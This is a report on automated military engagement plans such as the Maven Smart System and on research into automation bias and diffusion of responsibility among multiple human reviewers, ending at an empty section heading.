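# Team Review of Automated Engagement Plans and the Diffusion of Responsibility

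## What is an automated engagement plan, and who approves it?

An engagement plan is a proposal, submitted to a commander for approval, that matches targets with weapons or other effects (such as jamming a radar instead of bombing it) and includes timing and supporting data. Staff officers used to draw up such plans by hand. In several armed forces, software now does much of that work by picking out candidate targets, suggesting a weapon for each and ranking the options, and people then review the result. "Automated" refers only to this preparation. In US practice, a person still decides whether to carry out the plan, usually after several people have looked at it.

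Several reviewers may not catch the software's mistakes any better than one would. A second reviewer may notice what the first overlooked, but each may also look less closely because others are looking too, and may feel less answerable for the outcome because others share it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Most of the controlled evidence comes from outside the military, from flight crews and from paired checkers in medicine and industry, so it bears on targeting only indirectly. Applying it to targeting requires some idea of what the software produces and who reviews it.

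### From incoming data to a proposed strike

Software of this kind is a decision-support system. It gathers data and recommends targets or plans, but people make the decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds no single clear definition in the literature and lists six functions. Such a system takes in many kinds of data and organizes them into one knowledge base, generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays and workflows, and automates some of the steps that follow a decision. It also shares the knowledge base among everyone involved and connects directly to older systems, so nobody has to retype data. For an officer in charge of fires (artillery, missile and similar strikes), it might list likely threats in order of priority, with the units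 best able to engage each one. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender are systems of this kind.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over and built the present platform. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, described the system as "Google Earth for war", a map whose dots show elevation, coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe.

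A strike proposed through Maven begins with data feeds. In 2024 the copy of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. They include satellite imagery, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models, which learn from labeled pictures to recognize objects, search the imagery and mark possible targets. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a screen on which yellow boxes surround potential targets and blue outlines show friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst is supposed to confirm or reject the labels.

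Those labels can be wrong or too coarse to help. Manson reports that at an early stage Microsoft, one of the contractors, found finer categories too difficult and used only two, people and vehicles. The label "person" does not distinguish a fighter from a child, a distinction the laws of war require. She adds that the algorithms have since improved and that the early case does not represent them today.

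Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that, besides using live imagery, Maven produces candidate targets before and during a conflict by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases. The same plan can therefore include a truck that a drone filmed a few minutes ago and a building that was added to a database years ago.

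The AI Asset Tasking Recommender, a tool in Maven, then proposes a platform and munition for each target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a target, sees the strike assets nearby, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. A pairing consists of one target, one proposed weapon, a time and the data behind them, and an engagement plan is essentially a list of pairings.

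These systems now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and accounts differ on how much the models contribute. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude helps synchronize the other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Both accounts could be true if the model mostly summarizes and suggests, but a reviewer who reads a model's summary is still one step further from the underlying reports.

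### How much the US military uses it

The attraction of automated plans is speed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had previously worked across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The hundredfold cut in people who might notice something odd overstates the loss of scrutiny, because most of the 2,000 were probably not checking targets. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, estimated that 97 percent of the time used to go on gathering data.

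The CSIS explainer concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor or judgment, but it gives figures only for speed and headcount, not error rates.

By the autumn of 2026 Maven was close to standard equipment. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. At the end of March, Manson counted a little over 25,000 accounts, so the official figures may rest on a looser definition of a user. In October the Marine Corps announced that a new license opened the system to all its commands, including reserves. Under the old license, only certain commands had access, and only through one classified network, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Training is short for a system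 so widely used. Army instructors were developing an eight-hour standard operator course, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army, 2026).

Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. He did not say how many of those targets the software proposed and how many came from older planning, and Manson cautions that even the first day's thousand strikes were not all the work of AI.

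### The people in the approval chain

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax ran as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Neither statement specifies which humans. In practice they form an approval chain, the people who must review or sign a plan before anyone carries it out.

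Defense One passes on Joshi's outline of that chain. It is a journalist's summary and not official doctrine, but it gives the order of events:

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a given scenario.
2. The intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets, and lists of places not to strike.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the munitions available.
4. A lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes.
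5. The plans directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations staff uses the plan to write orders for the units that will fly the missions.

For aircraft the deliberate version of this cycle takes 72 hours, a timeline that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could shorten a good deal.

The two products of the second step that matter most for what follows are the target database and the no-strike list. The target database lists the places that the military regards as possible targets, thousands of them in a large campaign, and records what each one is. The no-strike list names places that forces must not attack, such as schools. The same directorate compiles both from much of the same information, so one outdated fact can cause errors in both. If a military building becomes a school and its record isn't updated, the building stays in the database as a target and isn't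 added to the no-strike list.

The intelligence staff is responsible for identifying what a target is, and the fires staff, which includes the weaponeer, is responsible for how to hit it. The legal adviser tells the commander whether the strike would be lawful and what its consequences would be. On Joshi's account, this is advice, and the commander makes the decision.

Some commands also have a civilian-harm specialist. The Pentagon formalized this role in 2022 under the name Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response and placed staff in the major regional commands. They tried to build a picture of daily life in combat zones, and sometimes acted as a "red team" assigned to argue against a proposed strike. Whether such a specialist sees a given plan now depends on the command. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that Defense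 Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced the program from just under 200 people to around two dozen. Central Command had 16 such staff, had said it needed at least nine, and entered the Iran war with one. Its leaders had warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification" if the program shrank. The warning was a forecast from people who wanted to keep their staff, but who also used its work. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time posts.

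The commander asks for the options at the start and chooses among them at the end, after they have passed through everyone else in the chain.

Maven may be changing the chain as well as speeding it up. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that Cukor wanted to end the separation between intelligence and operations, and that he put much of his effort into getting around the intelligence side and delivering AI straight to operators. He complained that good information arrived late or not at all. But a handover between two staffs also gives somebody a chance to look at a target again, and a shared screen removes some of those chances.

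### Automation bias and its two errors

Anyone who reviews a machine's proposal may develop automation bias, which means relying on the machine's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from driving. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot, which seemed to him to work almost perfectly. He reported in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in messages and calls.

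The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Weeks after McNeill's test, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and a driver who had been watching a movie died in the collision. He had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, which also played a part, but the system could not warn him of a trailer it had not recognized.

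A commission error means following a wrong machine recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. For example, the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches because faulty accounting software, which was not an AI system, made it look as if they had stolen money. Those in charge believed the software despite plenty of evidence against it, and even though it was unlikely that hundreds of branch managers had turned to fraud.

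To avoid an omission error, a reviewer has to look for something that nobody has pointed out. A commission error is easier to avoid because the contrary information already exists, and the reviewer only needs to consult it and give it due weight.

### An invented plan of 40 pairings

The following plan is an illustration. No armed force drew it up, and its numbers are round for the sake of easy arithmetic. A decision-support system proposes 40 pairings for the next day's strikes. Thirty-nine are sound, and pairing 23 rests on an outdated database entry. Part of the list looks like this, with a last column that no reviewer sees:

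| Pairing | Entry in the target database | Last update of the entry | Proposed weapon | What is really there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Air-defense radar | Last week | Cruise missile | Air-defense radar |
| 23 | Army vehicle workshop | Six years ago | Guided bomb | A clinic, since the army left four years ago |
| 24 | Ammunition bunker | Last month | Guided bomb | Ammunition bunker |

The software has made no mistake, given its inputs. The coordinates of pairing 23 are right, the building exists, and the bomb would suit a workshop of that size. The clinic is not on the no-strike list, and no blue outline surrounds it, because nobody told the intelligence staff that the army had left. A satellite image from last month shows ambulances at the door. Every reviewer can open the archive that holds the image, but the plan's summary screen does not display it.

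A reviewer could make either error on this line of the plan. A reviewer who trusts the missing outline, and so never asks whether the building has protected status, makes an omission error. A reviewer who approves the strike because the system recommends it, even though the image in the archive contradicts the entry, makes a commission error. This situation is plausible, since early reports of the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, also point to outdated intelligence.

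One bad pairing in 40 is 2.5 percent, an arbitrary figure and not an estimate of how often real systems err. A plan of 40 pairings is small by current standards. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, 40 would take less than two and a half minutes.

### Four ways to arrange the reviewers

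Suppose a commander wants more than one person to review the 40 pairings. The commander can organize the reviewers in four basic ways, and their chance of catching the problem with pairing 23 differs considerably among the four.

Two analysts can do the same check separately. Each goes through all 40 pairings to check whether the target matches its description in the database, and they compare results only when both have finished. This gives two separate chances that someone will consult the image archive. It is the purest form of human redundancy, which means giving the same check to more than one person so that one can catch what another misses. However, the analysts are not fully independent if both start with the machine's recommendation in front of them.

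They can instead work one after another. The first analyst checks the plan and passes it on, and the second repeats the check after the first has approved it. The analysts answer the same question and the plan gets the same number of checks as before, but the second analyst normally knows the first one's answer.

The two reviewers can instead discuss the plan's pairings and reach a single verdict. If one of them remembers that the army left that district, the other learns it at once. But the plan then gets only one decision, where side-by-side review would have produced two that could disagree.

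The last arrangement is specialist review, in which each person examines a different aspect of the same plan, such as the target's identity, the choice of weapon, or the law. With the same number of people, it covers more questions than the other three arrangements, but fewer people check each one.

Units have some freedom to choose among these. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that users of decision-support systems can design parallel or highly sequential workflows to suit the commander and the situation. The chain in Joshi's outline consists mostly of specialists reviewing one after another, with discussion wherever the staff meet.

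If the invented plan goes through such a chain, the weaponeer confirms that the bomb suits the workshop, and the lawyer considers the consequences of destroying an army workshop. Both answers would be correct if the building were still an army workshop, but it no longer is. The commander sees a military target with a suitable weapon and no legal objection. If the command has a civilian-harm specialist, five people have by then passed pairing 23, and two of them were responsible for asking what the building is used for now. Without the specialist, four people have passed it, and only the intelligence staff were responsible for asking.

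## Do crews and groups catch automation errors better than one person?

A second reviewer of pairing 23 might open the archive and notice the ambulances. Psychologists tested a similar idea in the late 1990s in simulated cockpits, where one or two people watched the instruments with help from a computer that sometimes failed. Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, found no sign that two people did better than one. The experiment was small, though, and its crews divided the work in a way that few targeting staffs would, so the result needs a close look before anyone applies it to an approval chain.

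### One person and a fallible aid

The researchers first measured how much a single person misses because of an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. The screen had four parts. In one, the student continuously used a joystick to keep a circle lined up with a moving target. Another showed the aircraft on a map, and the student pressed a button whenever it passed a marked point. A third showed a panel of gauges, and when one entered a red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button. The fourth showed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and told the student what to do.

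Half of the students had the aid and half did not. The researchers warned the first group that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and told them that the map and gauges were always accurate. Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, stayed silent on six (opportunities for omission errors) and gave a wrong instruction on another six (opportunities for commission errors).

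Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The unaided group's results show that people can do this task, but most did not do it reliably when a machine seemed to be doing it for them.

The aid still raised the total score. The table gives the average number of events each group handled correctly. The rows for events on which the aid failed were calculated by subtracting either Skitka's error counts or the other rows from the totals.

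| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

In her discussion, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 percent, but the averages imply 59 percent. The averages are better to use because they add up exactly to the total of 88.67.

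With the aid, users handled about 11 more events correctly when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. That is a net benefit if every event counts the same. A targeting staff can't weigh events equally, because approving 39 sound pairings faster does not make up for bombing a clinic.

The aid's wrong instructions caused more errors than its silences. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though gauges on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. The students believed the aid could be wrong. Their average guess was that it gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, while the actual figure was 94 percent.

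After the flights, the students rated statements such as "The AMA allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events" (the AMA was the monitoring aid). Among the 39 aided students in this analysis, stronger agreement correlated with more omission errors (0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Skitka calls this diffusion of responsibility. The correlations are large for a short questionnaire, but students who knew they had leaned on the aid may have described it this way in hindsight. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds (0.44 and 0.59), and the experiment cannot separate the two beliefs. The study also doesn't show whether students would off-load responsibility to a colleague as they did to a machine.

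A commission error can happen because a person never looks at the contrary evidence, or because the person sees it and trusts the machine more. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which they are flying an airliner, hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose between the two engines 18 times, with changes in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from +1 for always following the computer to −1 for always following the gauges, the average choice was 0.01. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, even when a mistake would have been riskier.

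The students in the simulator seem to have followed wrong instructions mainly because they did not check the gauges. If reviewers of engagement plans behave the same way, a second reviewer helps only by opening the archive. Showing last month's satellite image beside the database entry might help as much as adding a reviewer. That inference rests on a written exercise in which the students had no joystick task to distract them and knew the exact reliability of each source, which nobody knows for a target database.

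### Adding a second person

Skitka thought a second person might help or hurt, since people often perform better in company but also distract one another. The crew experiment used the same software but only four flights. Of its 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in 48 pairs. Each pair had a pilot and a copilot, assigned at random. Both had to monitor the whole display, but the pilot did all the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The copilot also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a real copilot's navigation and radio duties.

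The experiment also tested two possible remedies. A third of the crews learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another third learned that they *must*. The remaining third also had orders to verify everything, and they learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Within each group, half of the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

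Averaged over all conditions, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Adding a second person did not significantly change either figure, nor did the "Verify" prompt or the order to verify. In *Automation bias and errors*, the journal version of the study, Skitka et al. (2000) conclude that pairs and individuals were equally likely to miss what the aid missed and to follow it when it was wrong.

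Only the training about automation bias had any effect. Crews that received it still followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, more than two in five, compared with 3.84 for crews with the ordinary training and 3.31 for crews ordered to verify.

This effect is probably weaker than it looks in the NASA report, which gives an F statistic of 12.80. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and 12.80 would indicate a very strong effect. But with 32 crews in each training group, the report's own averages and standard deviations give an F of about 3.8. The numerator of that calculation is about 12.6, so someone may have copied the wrong number from the computer output. An F of 3.8 is still statistically significant by the usual test, but the gap between the bias training and the plain order to verify could then easily be due to chance.

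The training did not reduce omission errors. That makes some sense, because a wrong instruction gives a wary person something to check and a missing instruction does not. The Army could easily add a lesson on automation bias to its eight-hour Maven course, and it might make operators a little slower to accept a bad recommendation. But these results give no reason to think the lesson would help anyone notice that pairing 23 is missing its blue outline.

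### How much the null result rules out

An experiment that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. The NASA report gives no separate averages for pairs and individuals, but the number of crews and the spread of their scores show roughly how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

If each member of a pair had watched as carefully as a student working alone, their lapses had been unrelated, and a pair had missed an event only when both members missed it, the overall average of 1.85 omission errors would mean that individuals missed about 2.6 of the six events and pairs about 1.1. With 48 crews on each side, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. It would probably not have detected a gap of half an event, even though the second person would then be preventing about a quarter of the omissions. The result is therefore good evidence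 that the second student did not work as a full independent check, but it does little to show that the second student was useless.

Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so when a copilot saw a needle in the red, the copilot had to speak up and the pilot had to respond, all within ten seconds. Someone reviewing a list of strikes usually has more time and can hold up the list without needing another person to act.

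The multiplication problems matter more, because a copilot who spent most of the flight on them was hardly a second monitor. It would be natural for the copilot to put the sums first, since they gave the copilot something to show for the time and watching a normal gauge did not. This makes the experiment an unfair test of redundancy for a reviewer with no other job. But a lawyer or an intelligence officer on a busy staff has plenty of other work, and for them the arithmetic may be the most realistic part of the design.

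Nobody recorded what each person looked at. If pairs did no better than individuals, both members may have watched as carefully as a lone student but missed the same events because the joystick or the arithmetic occupied both at the same moments. Alternatively, each may have watched less because the other was watching. These explanations call for different remedies, and only experiments that measure each person's checking separately can distinguish them.

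The students were also novices who took part for course credit, and nothing bad happened if they missed a gauge. Professionals with lives at stake may take more care.

### Professional pilots

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier et al., 2001), a companion study by Skitka and Mosier's group, tested whether the error rates of single pilots and student teams would hold for professional aircrews in a simulated cockpit. The rates held, and automation bias persisted. Neither training about the bias nor a display prompt to verify the automated information had any effect.

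The study of pilots avoids the concern about relying on students, but according to Skitka, it included only two-person crews and no matching group of pilots flying alone. Any comparison with solo performers must therefore rely on earlier experiments. Only the student study compared one person with two under the same conditions, and its copilots were doing multiplication. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that a second person removes most automation errors, at least when both people have other things to do, but they don't establish the size of any smaller benefit.

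The two studies had different results on training, perhaps because the pilots already knew most of what the lesson contained. The simpler explanation is that the students' improvement was small, as the recalculated F suggests, and that the second study did not reproduce it.

Pilots' performance on an ordinary control leg best predicted their performance on the experimental legs, followed by the importance of the event. Pilots noticed more when more was at stake. This is less reassuring for a targeting staff, because pilots know that an engine matters more than a radio frequency, but the dangerous pairing on a list of 40 looks like the rest. If anything, staff are more likely to skim over an army vehicle workshop than an air-defense radar, because it is a duller target.

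In earlier simulator studies, some pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown. The researchers call this phantom memory, and Mosier et al. found it in two-person crews too. An officer who approved pairing 23 might therefore sincerely but wrongly remember having checked the imagery. Investigators would do better to rely on computer logs than on interviews to learn what reviewers looked at.

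### Groups that discuss an AI's advice

Reviewers of an engagement plan often have to agree, unlike Skitka's pairs. They also discuss a recommendation, perhaps with a score or a written explanation, which gives them more to argue about than a warning light gives pilots.

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had groups and individuals predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from an AI model. The groups relied on the model more than the individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When groups did overturn a wrong recommendation, they were more confident in their decision. They also gave the AI more of the credit for correct decisions. The groups did better on one measure of fairness, which compares how accurate predictions are for different kinds of defendant.

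This is the most direct evidence on whether discussion protects people against bad advice from software, and it suggests that discussion can make things worse. It may not transfer well to targeting. Nobody can know in advance whether a defendant will reoffend, so a group might reasonably rely on a statistical model. But a reviewer can find out what is at the coordinates of pairing 23 by opening the right image. Discussion might help more in that case, provided that one member of the group already knows what is there.

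In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran experiments in which one person made a decision after seeing an AI recommendation and sometimes a written second opinion. When the second opinion always appeared beside the AI's, people followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. This was true whether the opinion came from another person or a second AI model. When people could choose whether to ask a peer, they sometimes followed less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

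A commander might gladly accept the first of these trades, because wrongly rejecting a sound pairing wastes time or leaves a threat in place for another day, while approving pairing 23 kills patients. But others may soon start working around reviewers who reject too many sound pairings, and the experiments did not run long enough to show whether that happens.

It may also matter whether a group sees the AI's answer before it starts to talk. Natali et al. (2026) study this by comparing groups that deliberate first with groups that get the AI's input first. Each member also decides alone before the discussion, so the study can show whether the AI misled individuals or the group. It measures both following the AI when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. In approval chains for automated plans, the AI's input nearly always comes first.

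In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) followed 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams over 24 games of a trivia tournament. On the questions relevant here, each team first agreed on an answer without help. The players then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and settled on a final answer. The researchers recorded both team answers, so they could compare them before and after the AI advice in each of 1,440 decisions.

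The teams used the advice well overall. Their first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate's were right 59.4 percent of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time. That is slightly better than they would have done by picking the right answer from the two AIs whenever there was one. Teams that started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong AI answer only 1.7 percent of the time. When a team started with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, the team failed to switch 3.9 percent of the time.

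Compared with the students who obeyed 3.92 of six wrong instructions, these teams seem almost immune to bad advice. This is probably partly because they committed to an answer first and could compare the machine's answer with it. The players were also experts, and they could see the AI systems fail. The systems' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent on these questions, which the organizers had written to be difficult for both humans and machines. People who use an aid that is right most of the time get fewer reminders to be careful.

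The 1.7 percent figure also leaves out most of the wrong answers that teams accepted from the AI, since it covers only cases in which the team started with the right answer. In about half of all decisions, the players had no answer or little confidence in their own. The AI was right in 73.4 percent of these cases, and the players took an AI answer in 96.3 percent of them. If the answers they took were right at the same rate, the teams accepted close to 190 wrong answers this way, compared with roughly ten when they gave up a correct answer of their own. This is sensible on a trivia question, because a wrong guess does no harm. Reviewers of pairing 23 are in much the same position, since none of them knows independently what is in the building. But for them a wrong guess is worse than no answer, and they can withhold approval until somebody finds out.

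Gor and colleagues' tournament cannot show whether teams resist bad advice better than individuals, because it had no comparison group of people answering alone. It does show how teams make decisions. When players revised an answer, their most common reason was that the AI systems agreed (54.8 percent of revisions), followed by their own knowledge (35 percent). Only 2.2 percent of revisions were based on confidence scores, and players were right to neglect the scores, since those who followed them were correct about half the time.

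Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or echoed the wording of the question, but coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were better signs of a correct answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question did help teams abandon wrong answers. A reviewer who reads a language model's summary of an intelligence report could make the same mistake, because a fluent summary that quotes the database entry will look well supported even if the entry is out of date.

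The teams improved with practice. When the two AI systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1 percent of the time early on and 75 percent later. They could learn this because trivia players see the right answer soon after each question. A targeting staff may not learn for months, if ever, that a building was a clinic, and by then the reviewers may have approved thousands more pairings from the same software.

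When the two AI systems agreed, they were usually right. But when both gave the same wrong answer, teams that had started out right switched to it more than 10 percent of the time, about six times the overall rate. The data include few such cases, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The bigger problem was that teams failed to switch 64.5 percent of the time when one system repeated their own wrong answer and the other had the right one.

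The players had some reason to treat two systems as two opinions, since different people had built them, although many of the systems ran on the same few commercial models. Two tools on a targeting screen can be much less independent. If both read the same six-year-old entry for pairing 23, both will label it an army workshop.

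## Why do people check less when someone else is checking too?

Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but nobody could tell whether the copilots had watched the gauges less because the pilots were watching them too. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin later built a simulator that hides each reading until the user clicks on it, so the computer records every check. Their experiments show that people with a partner often check less, but the reason is harder to establish because three different things can cause the drop.

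A reviewer may put in less effort because others share the work, which is called social loafing. An observer can measure that effort in clicks or seconds. Diffusion of responsibility is feeling less responsible because others are involved, and a reviewer can feel this way and still work hard. A reviewer may also check less because they trust the machine's recommendation, even when they have no colleagues to rely on. In Skitka's simulator study, some students flying alone followed the aid's wrong instructions.

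An analyst who never opens the archive image for pairing 23 could be doing any of these, and the log would look the same. But the remedies differ. Giving the plan to a single reviewer might stop loafing, but it would do nothing about misplaced trust in the software.

### Bystanders and rope-pullers

The phrase "diffusion of responsibility" became well known through research on emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the voices began to stammer, asked for help and seemed to have a seizure. All the voices were recordings, and the intercom let only one person speak at a time, so students could not find out what the other listeners were doing. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 percent left the room to report the seizure before the voice cut out, compared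 with 62 percent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 percent of those who thought there were four.

Darley and Latané suggest three reasons why bystanders may not help. Bystanders share the duty to help, they share the blame for not helping, and they can assume that somebody is already doing something. The third reason is a guess about the facts and need not involve any feeling about responsibility, so an analyst who assumes that a colleague has already looked at the archive may feel fully responsible for pairing 23 and still not open the image.

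The victim needs only one listener to report the seizure. The paper gives the chance that at least one of *n* listeners does so as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that any one of them does. With the percentages above, this is about 85 percent whether there are one, two or five listeners. The additional listeners therefore made no difference to the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure, but they did delay it. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had about an even chance of having reported the seizure, while none of the students who believed there were four others had done so.

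Research on group effort began when a researcher named Ringelmann had workers pull a rope as hard as they could. Individuals averaged 63 kilograms, while groups of eight managed 248, about half of what eight separate pulls would add up to. But a group can lose force without anybody slacking, because its members pull at slightly different moments. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues removed that problem by having blindfolded people pull alone while believing that others were pulling too. The participants pulled at 90 percent of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner and at 85 percent when they believed they had more.

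Latané, Williams and Harkins named this effect social loafing in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979) and found it in students who clapped and cheered. Six students together produced only 40 percent of the combined sound pressure of six students performing separately. Some of that loss came from poor coordination, but people also tried less hard. In a second experiment, students wearing blindfolds and headphones shouted more quietly when they believed they were in a group, even if they were actually shouting alone.

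Checking tempts people to loaf more than rope-pulling does, because every kilogram adds to the pull on a rope, but a second analyst who sees the ambulances adds nothing once the first has spoken up. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams, whose 1993 meta-analysis pooled the research on loafing, argue that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to help bring about a result they value. According to Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, the meta-analysis implies that loafing increases when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, when the task seems unimportant, when the partner performs well, and when the partners' contributions duplicate each other. When two analysts run the same check on a plan, all of these conditions may well hold except the one about importance, since the analysts know that lives depend on the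 plan.

### Logging every check

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports the most detailed test of this. Its 36 participants, all but one of them students, ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant and did three jobs at once. They used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, and they opened and closed valves in the right sequence to change a coolant. In the third job, an automated system reported the state of one reaction chamber after another, such as "temperature high", and the action it was going to take. To verify a report, participants had to click two buttons that revealed the raw readings. The chamber disappeared if they did not start within five seconds.

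The researchers told everyone that the automation was reliable but not perfect, though it never failed in any of the 144 trials, which took about 48 minutes. They told one group that they would do all three jobs alone. They introduced each member of the other group to a partner, who would monitor the same chambers from a workstation behind a partition. They said that only the team's performance would count, so an error that one partner caught would count for both. In fact, the partners' computers weren't connected, and the researchers worked out each pair's joint score afterwards by combining the two logs.

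The table shows how many chambers people fully checked. It also shows what the same rates would mean for the invented plan if checking a chamber were like opening the archive image for a pairing.

| Who checked | Full checks out of 144 | Share | Pairings checked out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% | about 31 |
| One person with a supposed partner | 84.56 | 59% | about 23 |
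| Two supposed partners combined | 125.00 | 87% | about 35 |

The paper describes the first two figures as averages per block of trials, but a block had only 12 trials, so they must be totals.

People who believed they had a partner made about a quarter fewer checks than those working alone, a statistically significant difference (p = .03). Those working alone skipped about 32 chambers. They had no colleague to rely on, so their reasons were lack of time or trust in the machine. Those who believed they had a partner skipped about 28 more, which is a rough measure of how much loafing in this study added to the checks that people skip anyway.

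The gap also widened with time. Over the 48 minutes, people working alone checked slightly more, even though the automation was never wrong, which could have made them careless. People with a partner checked slightly less. The pairs' combined advantage was clearest in the first two blocks and then mostly disappeared.

Over the whole session, pairs checked about 13 more chambers than one person did, but the difference was not significant (p = .18). Cymek, Jahn and Manzey conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The published test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about six fewer checks than one person makes to about 31 more, which would be practically every chamber. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the degrees of freedom suggest that the test counted each pair's score twice.

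On the best estimate, the pairs kept around half of the gain that a second checker could have brought. Two people who each checked 78 percent of the chambers would together have covered about 137 if their lapses were unrelated. The pairs covered 125 on average.

"Loafing" may also be an unfair word, because participants with a partner may have moved some of their effort to the other two jobs, for which each of them was solely responsible. The paper does not report how well they did those jobs. An intelligence officer might likewise shift effort to an unfinished briefing when a colleague is reviewing the same list of strikes, and might be right to if the colleague is really checking it.

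In two earlier experiments with a similar setting (Domeinski and colleagues, 2007; Manzey and colleagues, 2013), people who thought they had a crewmate also made fewer checks and ran a higher risk of omission errors, according to Cymek and colleagues (2016). But people working alone checked nearly everything, which left pairs little room to do better, so neither experiment could show whether two people perform better than one.

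### The effect of expecting individual feedback

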